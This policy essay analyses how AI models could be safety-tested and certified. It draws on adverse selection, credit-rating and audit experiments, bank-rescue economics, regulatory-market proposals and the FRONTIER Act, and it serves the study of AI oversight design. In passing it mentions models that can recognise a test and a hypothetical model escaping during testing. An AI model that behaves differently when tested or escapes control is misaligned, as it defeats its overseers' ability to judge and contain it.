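Schemes that don't verify compliance can still attract reputable members. The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Members promised to follow more than 100 management practices and assessed their own progress. The program did not require outside verification, and in its first decade the association expelled no one for falling short.

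In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each plant's officially reported emissions by toxicity and compared the total with what a plant of that size and type would normally emit. Firms that polluted more than was normal for their sector were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and so were firms in dirtier sectors. This fits the second view. A company at risk of a lawsuit or an accident gets some protection if it can show that it followed the industry's code.

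Large companies were also more likely to belong, as were those whose names or brands business students recognised. King and Lenox argue that a company like DuPont gains so much from the industry's good reputation that joining is worthwhile even if others do nothing. They found no sign of clean firms leaving to avoid being associated with dirty ones, or of dirty firms joining in a rush. A lax scheme can therefore keep a stable mix of clean and dirty firms for years, without necessarily ending up with only the worst.

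Members cut their emissions no faster than other firms. In some estimates they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. King and Lenox also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than other firms even if they weren't.

Lenox and Jennifer Nash later compared four trade-association programmes, using more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) reports that dirtier firms tended to join at least one programme and cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules, and the less successful ones did not. Lenox offers this link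 as speculation, and four programmes are too few to rule out other differences. TRUSTe fits the pattern, though, as Edelman cites a report that it revoked only two certificates in its first ten years.

A record of expulsions is useful because outsiders can check it without testing any models. A private AI certifier that has never refused or withdrawn a certificate may have excellent clients, or it may be lax. None of these schemes had a public rival offering the same check, as England's private building inspectors do, so they are evidence about who seeks a lenient seal but not about who leaves a public programme to get one.

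### Shopping for a certifier

A developer with several certifiers to choose from can pick the one most likely to approve, but that approval may not be worth much. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, analyse how anyone who needs a certifier to persuade others, such as a company promoting a technical standard, chooses one. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve, but its approval makes users more willing to adopt the product or to pay more for it.

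In their model, sponsors with more attractive products use friendlier certifiers, because users need less persuading. This counts against the view that the worst applicants always choose the most lenient certifier. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, by Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, reports similar evidence that better standards tended to go to bodies that were friendlier to the sponsor. In the invented example, the famous safe developer likewise has little need for a strict test. It gains only 0.0125 from one, so a small extra delay would put it off. A friendly certifier's clients could therefore include both companies that can't pass a strict test and companies that see no need to take one, and an outsider would struggle to tell them apart.

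Lerner and Tirole's certifiers vary in how much they care about the people who rely on them. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to default, have a more direct reason to be lenient, because the companies that issue the investments pay for the ratings. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model an issuer that sees an agency's proposed rating before deciding whether to buy it. If the rating is poor, the issuer doesn't pay and investors never see it. Some investors allow for this, while others take published ratings at face value. An agency that inflates a rating earns its fee at once but loses some of its reputation if the investment later defaults.

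In this model, two rating agencies can serve the market worse than one, because a second agency gives the issuer another chance at a good rating to show trusting investors. This can outweigh any information the second rating adds. Agencies inflate ratings more when trusting investors are common and when defaults that would expose the inflation are unlikely, so inflation is worst in a boom.

Shopping among certifiers is harmful even if every certifier is strict and honest. Suppose the risky developer in the earlier example can hide a failure, so that a failed test leaves its rating at 0.5 instead of cutting it to 0.2. One attempt at the strict test now gives it an expected rating of 0.635, so it applies. If it can go to three equally strict certifiers whose errors are unrelated, it has a 66% chance of at least one pass, and its expected rating is about 0.80, as good as with the lax certificate.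 Audiences could prevent this by distrusting any developer that publishes only one result, but they would have to know how many tests it had taken.

Bolton and colleagues consider a reform, agreed between New York's attorney general and the three main rating agencies, that makes issuers pay before they know the rating. In their model, this removes the agencies' reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still hide bad ones, so they would also require publication of every rating an issuer requests. They warn that an agency may put less effort into accuracy once its fee is secure. A public tester that charges nothing has no fee to gain by inflating its findings, but developers can shop around just as easily if they may keep those findings secret and go to another tester.

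### Auditors that polluters choose and pay

The Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit from a private firm that they chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that took both the choice of auditor and the payment away from about half of 473 plants, selected at random.

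Plants in the reformed group had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

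Under the old system, repeat measurements showed that 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, with many of the false figures just below that limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to do this. Plants in the reformed group then cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms reported more honestly where the client had not chosen them, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each part of the reform contributed, because they introduced the parts as a package. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, for instance, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when someone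 checks a fifth of the readings.

Gujarat already had rules against conflicts of interest. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, each team could audit at most 15 plants, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Brundage and colleagues propose further safeguards for AI auditors, such as public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and limits on selling other services to the companies they audit. The Gujarat results suggest that such rules may do little while the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

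The problem was visible in audit prices before anyone repeated a measurement. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. AI certifiers' prices can be checked in the same way. A certifier that charges less than the cost of the computing needed for the tests it lists is either losing money or not running them properly.

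The experiment cannot show who would leave a public tester, because every eligible plant needed a private audit. Plants under the new rules submitted audits at about the same rate as the others. But the results do support the premise that those with the most to hide benefit most from leniency. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and those plants changed the most once auditors began reporting truthfully.

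### What reputation can do

Several American laws and bills would let AI developers choose and pay their own IVOs, the private certifiers that government licenses. Weil's essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) compares IVOs to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. An IVO that wants repeat business has a reason to grade leniently, and a developer that shops around will find one that does. Weil would prefer compulsory liability insurance, which would make the assessor pay for its mistakes.

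The problem gets worse if a certificate also protects the developer in court, as it would have under SB 813, a failed Californian bill. Weil argues that developers would then do only what earns the protection instead of reducing risk in any way that is worth the cost. Legal protection also doesn't depend on what customers believe, so a lax certificate would still protect the developer after everyone learned it was lax. Similarly, a certificate that excused a developer from public testing would still be useful to the developer.

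Supporters of IVOs expect government to revoke the licences of lenient IVOs. Weil replies that officials would need enough expertise to second-guess the IVOs' technical judgements, and that a government with that expertise would have less reason to outsource the work. A skilled public tester could supply the expertise, but only if it still tested risky models.

The main counterargument is that certifiers depend on their reputations. In Fortune (2026), Freedman and Hadfield point to financial audits, which became an expected sign of a credible company, and argue that independent verification of AI could become a trusted signal in the same way. Lerner and Tirole's model partly supports them, since approval from a certifier known to be lenient persuades fewer people. Defenders of client-paid certification also cite Underwriters Laboratories, a private body that manufacturers have long paid to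 test electrical goods and whose mark people trust.

Weil accepts that certifiers have some reason to be rigorous, since they could lose their reputation or licence, but expects pressure from developers to outweigh it. In Weil's account, Underwriters Laboratories works because the people who buy a toaster are the ones it might burn, so they insist on a reliable safety mark. An AI system can harm people who never bought it, for example by attacking another company's computers, so its customers have less reason to care how strict the certifier was.

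Reputation disciplines a certifier more when it has more clients. Suppose a certifier has *n* equally valuable clients, and one of them deserves to fail. If the certifier fails that client, the client leaves. If it passes the client, it keeps all its clients unless the leniency is exposed, in which case it loses them all. Passing the client is therefore more profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 1/*n*. That threshold is 2.5% for a certifier with 40 clients and one third for a certifier with three.

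Certifiers of the most advanced models are closer to the second case. Six American companies have agreed to outside audits, so even an auditor that won half of them would have only three such clients. Tech Policy Press notes that many independent assessors are small and so risk becoming financially dependent on the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could reduce their dependence on any one client by also working for companies outside frontier AI.

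Certifiers' failures may also come to light slowly or rarely. TRUSTe's alleged lapses began in 2006, and the regulator settled with it in 2014. If a certifier wrongly passes a model that has a small chance of causing a catastrophe, the catastrophe usually won't happen and the certifier's reputation won't suffer.

Repeat business from a developer can make a certifier more lenient. The certifier has a reason to be strict if it wants customers, insurers and officials to keep trusting its verdicts, but it also has a reason to go easy on a developer it wants back next year. Bolton and colleagues find that a credit rating agency is more likely to inflate ratings for an issuer that returns often or brings large deals, and they cite studies of real ratings that fit this finding.

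AI developers' most important audiences may be harder to fool than the web users who trusted a seal. A bank or government department buying an AI system can ask which tests a certifier ran, how many applicants it failed and whether the developer went to another certifier first. If enough large buyers ask, a lax certificate will lose its value as a signal fairly quickly. But it could still draw the riskiest developers away from the public tester if the law accepts it in place of the public test.

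## The case for a public tester that takes the hardest cases

In the earlier example of ten developers, seven went to private certifiers and the public tester kept the three models that cost the most to test. A government might want that result, with private certifiers handling routine models and the public tester concentrating on models that could be dangerous, that need secret information to test, or whose risks nobody understands well. The public tester's cases would then be riskier and costlier than average by design.

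Research on bank rescues offers formal support for this view. After the 2008 financial crisis, economists asked what a government should do when adverse selection stops a market from working, and one answer was that the government should take on the worst cases itself.

### Buying the worst assets

Tirole (2011), in *Overcoming Adverse Selection*, models firms that must sell an existing asset, such as a bundle of loans, to fund a new project. Each firm knows how good its asset is, but buyers do not.

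Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 firms own assets whose values are evenly spread between zero and $100m. Each firm has a project that costs $40m and would earn a profit of $20m. At a price of $40m, a firm will sell any asset worth less than $60m, because the project's profit makes up the difference. Those assets are worth only $30m on average, so buyers would lose $10m on each and won't pay $40m. A lower price would not cover the cost of the project, so no firm sells and no project goes ahead.

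The government then offers $40m per asset, and the 20 firms with assets worth less than $20m accept. The other 40 firms willing to sell at that price own assets worth $20m to $60m, or $40m on average, so private buyers can now pay them $40m each and break even. All 60 firms' projects go ahead and earn $1.2bn. The government loses $600m because it paid $800m for assets worth $200m, but that money goes to the firms, so society has not lost it. In Tirole's framework, the rescue is worthwhile unless each dollar of tax does more than $2 of additional damage to the economy.

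The government has to overpay because firms expect the private market to recover, and they would wait for it if offered less than private buyers will pay later. The government also can't buy from all 60 firms at $40m. If it did, only good assets would remain, private buyers would bid more for them, and firms would turn the government down to get the higher price.

The weakest firms sell to the government even though private buyers also pay $40m. Tirole explains this by adding a tiny chance that the private market closes again before a firm can sell. A firm with a good asset loses less if that happens, because the asset it keeps is worth more, so it is more willing to wait.

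### What joining a programme reveals

*Optimal Interventions in Markets with Adverse Selection* (Philippon and Skreta, 2012) studies firms that borrow instead of selling assets. Lenders can't tell strong firms from weak ones, so they charge everyone the same interest rate. That rate is too high for the strongest firms, which are the most likely to repay in full, so they stop borrowing and give up profitable investments.

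When the government offers loans, private lenders watch which firms accept. They infer that firms in the programme are weaker on average than firms outside it, so they lower the rate for those outside. This makes staying out more attractive, and the government has to improve its terms to get any firm to take part. A firm's alternative to the government's offer therefore depends on which other firms accept, whereas most earlier models of this kind treat it as fixed.

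The government can't avoid the problem by attracting only strong firms. Philippon and Skreta prove that if one firm would rather invest with the government's help than borrow privately, every weaker firm would too. They and Tirole both conclude that closing the private market would not make the programme cheaper.

The government should judge whether the programme works by the interest rate that firms outside it pay, because the number of firms inside is a poor guide. If the government in the example above also bought from 20 of the 40 private sellers, picked at random, it would pay them $40m each for assets worth $40m on average. Its loss would still be $600m, and private buyers would face the same mix as before. Similarly, Philippon and Skreta show that loan programmes of very different sizes can produce the same investment at the same cost.

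In their March 2010 draft, which had only good and bad banks, Philippon and Skreta found that programmes drawing in all banks were better than programmes drawing in only troubled ones. If only troubled banks join, staying out marks a bank as good, so the government has to pay more to get any bank to join. The published article allows for many grades of firm and no longer ranks programmes this way. The result that no programme can attract only good borrowers is more robust, appearing in the March draft, their November 2010 draft and the published article.

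The published article therefore supports only the claim that a small programme for weak cases need not cost more than a large one. Tirole goes further and concludes that if each firm costs the government even a tiny amount to handle, the best policy is to take only the weakest. This matters more for AI than for banks, because a safety test uses staff time and computing even when the model turns out to be harmless.

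### Banks get paid to join

The same logic could apply to AI models. Suppose hospitals will buy privately certified models only if at least three-quarters of them are safe. If six of the ten models on offer are safe, hospitals buy none. If the public tester takes two of the four risky models off the market for closer study, six of the remaining eight are safe and hospitals start buying. Both models in the public pool are risky, and removing them from the market makes private certificates worth more.

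But the two risky developers need a reason to go to the public tester. Banks had one in 2008, when the US government paid the nine largest $125bn for assets worth $86bn to $109bn, according to figures cited in *Bailout Stigma* (Che, Choe and Rhee, 2020). A safety test, by contrast, takes up a developer's time, requires it to reveal secrets, and may expose a fault.

In the earlier ratings example, taking the strict public test raised the safe developer's expected rating from 0.9 to 0.9125 and cut the risky one's from 0.5 to 0.425. A reward for taking the test would have to be worth at least 0.075 to attract the risky developer, and the safe one would accept it too. A reward for passing would have to be worth at least 0.25, because the risky developer has only a 30% chance of earning it. A voluntary safety test therefore can't attract only risky developers by rewarding everyone who takes it,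 which is the reverse of Philippon and Skreta's result that a rescue programme can't attract only strong firms.

To attract the hard cases, the government needs to offer something that their developers value more than other developers do. Secret knowledge of threats may qualify. A developer whose model could help someone attack a power grid can learn more from officials who know how such attacks happen than the developer of a weak model can. When Microsoft agreed to government testing in May 2026, its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that CAISI's national security expertise complemented the company's own tests, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. CAISI announced that specialists from several agencies also give feedback on the tests through a joint task force. But this knowledge appeals only to developers that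 want to find their models' faults. A developer that expects a bad result and plans to release the model anyway would rather avoid the test.

Government contracts are a stronger incentive but a less precise one, because they attract companies that sell to the government, whether or not their models are risky. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes technology companies offering the White House safety ideas to keep federal contracts coming. If officials give contracts only to developers whose models do well in testing, the contracts will mostly attract safe developers.

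Legal protection could be better targeted. A law could stop courts and regulators from using a public tester's findings against a developer that had submitted its model voluntarily and fixed the faults. Developers that expected serious faults would gain the most. But people harmed before the repair might lose evidence they needed in court. Any generous reward for bringing in a risky model also weakens the incentive to build a safe one. Tirole finds the same problem with rescues, since firms that expect one put less effort into having good assets.

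A government could avoid paying by making the test compulsory for hard cases. Risky developers could then not opt out, but officials would need a way to identify hard cases before testing them.

### Stigma

Taking government help can hurt a firm's reputation. Ford refused rescue loans in 2008 so it could present itself as the healthiest of Detroit's carmakers. Tirole notes that most of the banks that took part in Britain's bank rescue that year were weak, while stronger ones such as Barclays raised money privately.

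Tirole leaves stigma out of the formal model. In Philippon and Skreta's model, lenders treat joining a rescue as a sign of weakness, but firms raise money only once, so a bad reputation can't hurt them later. Che and colleagues add a second round, in which buyers know who took help in the first. The government then has to pay more to persuade firms to join. Some strong firms may take the money and stay out of the second round to avoid the stigma, which can leave the market worse off than with no rescue. If the offer is generous enough, though, many weak firms accept it, and refusing becomes a sign of strength. The rescue can then help even the strong firms that refuse it, because they get better terms in the second round.

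In that model, refusing help is convincing because it is expensive. Ford gave up cheap loans when it had few other ways to raise money. But a developer that declines a public safety test saves itself time and effort, so declining is not evidence that its AI model is safe.

Taking the public test could still carry a stigma. If developers with easy cases chose private certification and the public tester became known for problem models, submitting a model would look like an admission that something was wrong with it. If testing were voluntary, the public tester could then lose the hard cases it had chosen to specialise in.

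The US Treasury dealt with this in 2008 by bringing strong and weak banks into its rescue program, TARP, at the same time. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson pressed the heads of the nine largest banks to join together, so that joining would not mark any of them as weak. *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions* (Calomiris and Khan 2015) also describes the pressure on the largest banks. Voluntary AI testing in the United States works in a similar way. Five major developers take part, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, so none of them stands out. If private certificates let the safest of the five leave, the others would stand out as less safe.

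Early commitment can also help. In Philippon and Skreta's March 2010 draft, a programme can even make a profit for the government if banks must decide whether to join before they learn what their assets are worth. Their decisions then reveal nothing, and good banks have no reason to stay out. An AI developer could commit a model to public testing before training it, when nobody knows how it will behave. The commitment would have to be binding, because a developer that can withdraw after seeing its own test results is like a bank that knows its assets are bad.

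A public tester could also keep its list of cases secret. Che and colleagues find that a government can do no better than a single rescue offer that hides who accepted it. But if the tester's list were secret, customers would learn nothing from the tests, and legislators would find it harder to see what they were funding. Che and colleagues also find that offering several rescue programmes makes stigma worse, because a firm's choice among them reveals more about it. Separate public tests for "ordinary" and "dangerous" models could have the same effect if developers chose between them.

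Stigma may be weaker for AI than for banks, because a model can be a hard case just because it is very capable. According to News Ghana, Anthropic said that its Mythos model was far ahead of others in cybersecurity, and a company may be happy to advertise such an ability. Selection marks a developer as advanced if the government selects every model above a certain level of hacking skill, but developers will want to avoid it if the government selects those it suspects of carelessness.

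### Nine systems of auditing

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to work out which AI audits public bodies should run. They compared nine auditing systems in industries such as aviation, medical software, accounting and nuclear cybersecurity. Eight are American, and the ninth, which covers large online platforms, is European.

For each industry, they scored four features that together make an audit "critical":

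- how uncertain the risks are
- how much harm outsiders could suffer
- how much it costs to verify a company's claims
- how sensitive the information is

The study scored and ranked the industries using rough measures, such as the length of technical standards as a sign of uncertainty and the official secrecy rating of the documents an auditor needs. It then compared the scores with the government's role in writing the audit, collecting evidence and judging it.

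Government bodies did more of the work where audits were more critical and where a few large companies dominated the industry. In aviation, they were heavily involved at every stage. For radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and government checked only the auditors. These devices are numerous and varied, and a faulty one does relatively little harm.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in testing AI models for critical risks, such as threats to national security, when the test needs sensitive information or access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could check a company's management and most of its security, and run tests that need only an ordinary user's access.

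This plan divides work by type of test, whereas the bank models divide it by type of firm. This matters for adverse selection because no developer leaves the public pool if the public tester runs the most dangerous tests on every advanced model and private auditors check every developer's management. The public tester can then take the hardest work without being left with only suspect developers. The US government has moved some way in this direction. Its voluntary framework of August 2026 covers the hacking abilities of advanced American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

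Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union could need hundreds of people for auditing, far more than a programme that only supervises private auditors. They took the number of government auditors in other industries and scaled it to an American AI industry with revenue of $25bn. Scaling from aviation gives 600 to 900 people, and scaling from medical devices gives 100 to 200. They call these figures a first, simplistic estimate and accept that an industry's size may not match its need for audits. For example, a handful of large developers could need fewer audits than hundreds of small ones with the same total revenue.

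The study's main weakness is that Stein and colleagues did not measure whether any of the nine systems works well. They describe who does the auditing and assume that a system is effective if its auditors suit the risks. Nine cases aren't enough to tell whether government is heavily involved in aviation because public auditing prevents crashes or because crashes make headlines and politicians want to be seen to act.

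Later work has kept the division but qualified parts of it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) repeats the recommendation that public auditors with security clearances should test for critical risks. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to the design of tests in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* They propose nine criteria and a two-step process for identifying first who is able to develop a test and then who is best suited to do it. They consider government well suited to tests that need classified information or strong independence from AI companies, but they warn against exaggerating the need for secrecy. Much of the work on biological risks, for example, needs no security clearance, because a test can measure whether a model helps with ordinary laboratory problems. If they are right, the secret part of the public tester's work may be fairly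 small.

Brundage and colleagues would give private auditors a larger role. They doubt that governments can keep up with fast-changing systems that require specialised skills, and they don't want one institution to hold most of the power over AI oversight.

The boundary between public and private testing could also move over time. Stein and colleagues found that in aviation, health care and several other industries, public bodies learned from continued access to information, wrote more standard guidelines and gradually let private auditors take over some of the work. A public AI tester that did the same would always be left with difficult cases, because it would hand over each kind of test once it became routine.

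### Losing the comparison group

A tester that sees only hard cases may be unable to judge the rest. Suppose 100 models need testing in a year. The public tester takes 20 and fails eight, and private certifiers test 80 and fail four. Perhaps only four of those 80 models were dangerous and the certifiers caught them all, or perhaps 12 were dangerous and the certifiers passed eight. The public tester's records would be the same either way. Comparing the failure rates of 40% and 5% doesn't help, because the government deliberately sent the difficult models to the public tester.

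The bank models avoid this problem because private lenders risk their own money. They lose money if they misjudge the firms outside the programme, so the interest rate they charge is useful evidence about those firms. Philippon and Skreta argue that the government should not be the only lender, because the government can use private rates to discourage firms from taking extra risks. An AI certifier usually collects its fee whether or not the model later causes harm, so its price is much weaker evidence of safety. Insurance premiums might be more informative if insurers had to pay for harm caused by certified models, but they would have little data on rare disasters.

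A public tester can recover some of the comparison without anyone's permission by buying access to certified models once they are on sale and running its usual tests on them. This would show whether a worrying score is unusual or whether models already on the market score just as high. But the version sold to customers still has its safeguards, and the tester would discover any problem only after release. A shared set of tests would also help. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced a platform that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data. If the platform covered dangerous abilities, public and private testers could compare the models they test on the same scale.

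Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies have a right to see the information that both developers and private auditors hold. They warn that those who learn the most from inside access may not share what they learn, citing oil companies' research on climate change and the auditors in the Enron accounting scandal. But a lenient certifier's records may show no problems. In Gujarat, repeat measurements were needed to show that auditors had reported false readings, so a public AI tester would probably need to retest some certified models itself.

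The comparison group also matters for deciding which models are hard. If private certifiers make that decision, a dangerous model that looks routine may never reach the public tester, which would not know what it had missed. Certifiers are more likely to misjudge a model that can recognise a test. Dividing the work by type of test reduces the danger, because the public tester would run its hacking and weapons tests on every advanced model, including those that seem harmless. It would have to pay for many tests that find nothing, but it would learn from them what a safe model looks like.

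## The case for private certification under public licence

A government could also leave all the testing to private certifiers. It would decide how safe AI models have to be, license certifiers to check them, and withdraw the licence of any certifier that did the job badly. Every developer would have to use a licensed certifier, so there would be no public testing programme for the easy cases to leave.

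### Regulatory markets

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, call this arrangement a regulatory market. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators, which can be companies or nonprofits, work out how to achieve it and sell their services to developers. Each developer must buy from one of them but may choose which one and switch. In theory, the regulators compete on price and efficiency but not on leniency, because a regulator that misses the government's target loses its licence.

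Clark and Hadfield favour a market mainly because it would attract money and engineers. In 2017, Google's parent company spent $16.5bn on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation's whole budget was about $6bn. If developers had to buy regulation, safety researchers could leave AI companies and start businesses that sold it.

Hadfield and Clark developed the idea further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023; final version 2026), applying it to the risk that AI models will help people make biological weapons. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a scheme would cover. The government would set a date by which every developer of advanced models had to hire a licensed "red-teaming" company, which tries to make a model misbehave. A panel of experts would license only companies whose approval of a model justified high confidence that the strongest known attacks could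 not make it help people build these weapons. The panel would decide what counted as high confidence and raise the standard as attacks improved.

Hadfield and Clark want governments to set the outcomes because they distrust the usual alternative, standards written by industry committees. Under the main international standard for managing AI, a company sets objectives such as fairness but decides for itself what they mean. The public also can't easily check such standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the 14 available in 2022 and had to agree not to share them.

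### Where the sorting moves

If all ten developers in the earlier example had to use private certifiers, each would pay for its own test plus the $1m margin, or $65m in total. No developer would subsidise another, so one developer's choice of certifier would not raise another's bill. The four developers that skipped testing when it cost more than $7m would have to pay up to $11m or keep their models off the market.

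Risky developers would still have a reason to look for a lenient certifier, and strict certifiers might turn them away, especially if a certifier could lose its licence over a client's failure.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a certifier earns a profit of $5m a year from each of three safe clients. A fourth developer applies, and there is a 40% chance that its model will cause a scandal that ends the certifier's licence and wipes out the year's profit. The certifier would need to earn $10m from the new client to break even on average, twice what it earns from each of the others. If it can't charge enough for that, it will refuse. A harsh penalty for mistakes can therefore leave the riskiest developer with only a careless certifier willing to take it on.

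### Dean Ball's voluntary version

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary certification. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit their clients once a year. As a reward for getting certified, a developer would be protected from compensation claims by people harmed when a customer misused its model. The developer would still be liable for harm from its own use of a model, for example if one escaped during a test and defrauded people. It would lose the protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

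Ball compares AI to the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and Ball argues that a developer can't foresee every misuse of something as general as intelligence. Without protection from lawsuits over misuse, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would write the first safety standards case by case.

This version again raises the question of who joins, since a developer gains from certification if it expects to avoid more in damages than it would spend on meeting the standard. For example, a careful developer that expects $5m a year in misuse claims and would have to spend $10m to qualify would stay out. A second developer that expects $40m in claims and could qualify for $25m would join. A third expects $60m in claims but has so many faults to fix that qualifying would cost $100m, so it would also stay out. The certified group would then exclude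 both the safest developer and the most dangerous one.

Ball's safeguard against lenient certifiers is collective punishment. If the commission revokes a certifier's licence, all of its clients lose their legal protection, even those that did nothing wrong. Suppose each client of a lenient certifier has a 5% chance a year of causing a harm that leads to revocation. A developer that shares the certifier with one other client has a 5% chance of losing its protection because of the other's failure. With five other clients, the chance is about 23%, so a careful developer has good reason to avoid a lenient certifier with many clients.

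But that calculation assumes officials would revoke the licence. If most of the industry used the same certifier, revocation would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once, and officials might not dare. Clark and Hadfield describe this problem with credit rating agencies. So many financial rules relied on the agencies' ratings that officials could not credibly threaten to withdraw their approval of the agencies. Developers might then be safest from punishment if they chose the most widely used certifier, the opposite of what Ball intends.

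Ball's plan doesn't require the government to stop testing. Ball's list of safeguards that a governance system might encourage includes giving models to the government before release for national security tests. A certifier could make this a condition of its certificate, and private certification would then bring developers into the public testing pool.

### Paying regulators to be vigilant

A private regulator needs an incentive to invest in catching unsafe developers. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models two ways for a government to provide one.

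In their model, AI companies race to bring a new system to market. A company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster that would cost it the prize. Each private regulator chooses whether to spend money on good detection methods. In the main example, these cost 1 unit and let the regulator catch an unsafe company 60% of the time; without that spending, it catches none. The regulator slows any unsafe company it catches to half the speed of a safe one. Companies can see how good their regulator is before they decide how safe to be.

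Regulation is useful only when the risk of disaster is in a middle range, where companies skip safety work that society would rather they did. If skipping it makes a company 1.5 times as fast, the formulas give a range of roughly 33% to 78%. At lower risks, society gains more from speed than it loses from disasters, and at higher risks, companies are careful for their own sake.

The obvious incentive, a bounty paid to a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company, leads regulators to stop investing in detection. Suppose the bounty is 1.2 units and detection costs 1 unit. A good regulator deters companies from behaving unsafely, so it catches nobody and loses the 1 unit it spent, while a regulator that spends nothing breaks even. Once regulators stop investing, companies go back to behaving unsafely.

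Bova and colleagues recommend a "vigilant incentive". The government pays every regulator 1.2 units for each company it oversees but takes the money back if the regulator misses unsafe behaviour it should have caught. A good regulator again deters companies from behaving unsafely, but this time it keeps the payment and makes a profit of 0.2. A lazy regulator misses its companies' unsafe behaviour, so it loses the payment and ends up with nothing.

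Regulators and companies in the model learn by copying whoever is doing well. Under the bounty, almost all regulators end up lazy and almost all companies end up unsafe. Under the vigilant incentive, many but not all regulators invest. If companies have become safe out of habit, a regulator can stop investing and still get paid, because there is nothing for it to miss. Some companies then notice and start taking risks again.

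Bova and colleagues also compare this market with a government regulator that catches unsafe companies at the same rate. The government regulator prevents more unsafe behaviour, but it also slows companies down where society would prefer speed. Private regulators stop investing where they can't deter anyone, so they cause less of this unwanted delay, and on balance the market does better.

That comparison may not carry over to the most dangerous AI models. In the basic model, a disaster hurts only the company that caused it. When Bova and colleagues add large harms to the public, excessive regulation stops being an important concern, so the market's main advantage matters much less, while the government regulator still prevents more unsafe behaviour. The simulations also have 50 regulators and 50 companies, far more companies than there are developers at the frontier.

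The vigilant incentive also needs a public body that can find what the private regulators missed, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge. They assume in their calculations that it finds everything. If it notices only a fraction *m* of the failures, a lazy regulator keeps its payment *g* with probability 1 − *m*, so it expects *g*(1 − *m*), while a good one makes *g* − 1. Being good pays better only if *g* is more than 1/*m*, so a government that saves money on its own experts would have to spend more on keeping private regulators honest. The payment has to exceed 2 units if officials notice half of the failures, and 10 if they notice one in ten.

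### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require the largest AI developers to use a licensed IVO. It sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of those below it (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*).

| Tier | Who is in it | Outside check |
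|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | None required |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50m and at least $1bn of AI development spending over three years | Yearly audit by an independent third party |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn of AI development spending over three years | Yearly audit, plus an IVO that reports at least every six months |

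The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own published safety framework. It needs relevant experience but no licence, and its fee can't depend on what it finds. The IVO judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough, which under the bill means that they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1bn of damage.

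Developers would choose and hire their own IVOs, which would create a conflict of interest. But an IVO must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so a developer could not hide a bad report and try another IVO.

The Commerce Department would keep considerable power. A new under secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, license IVOs, and see their unredacted reports. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods. An IVO that found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it.

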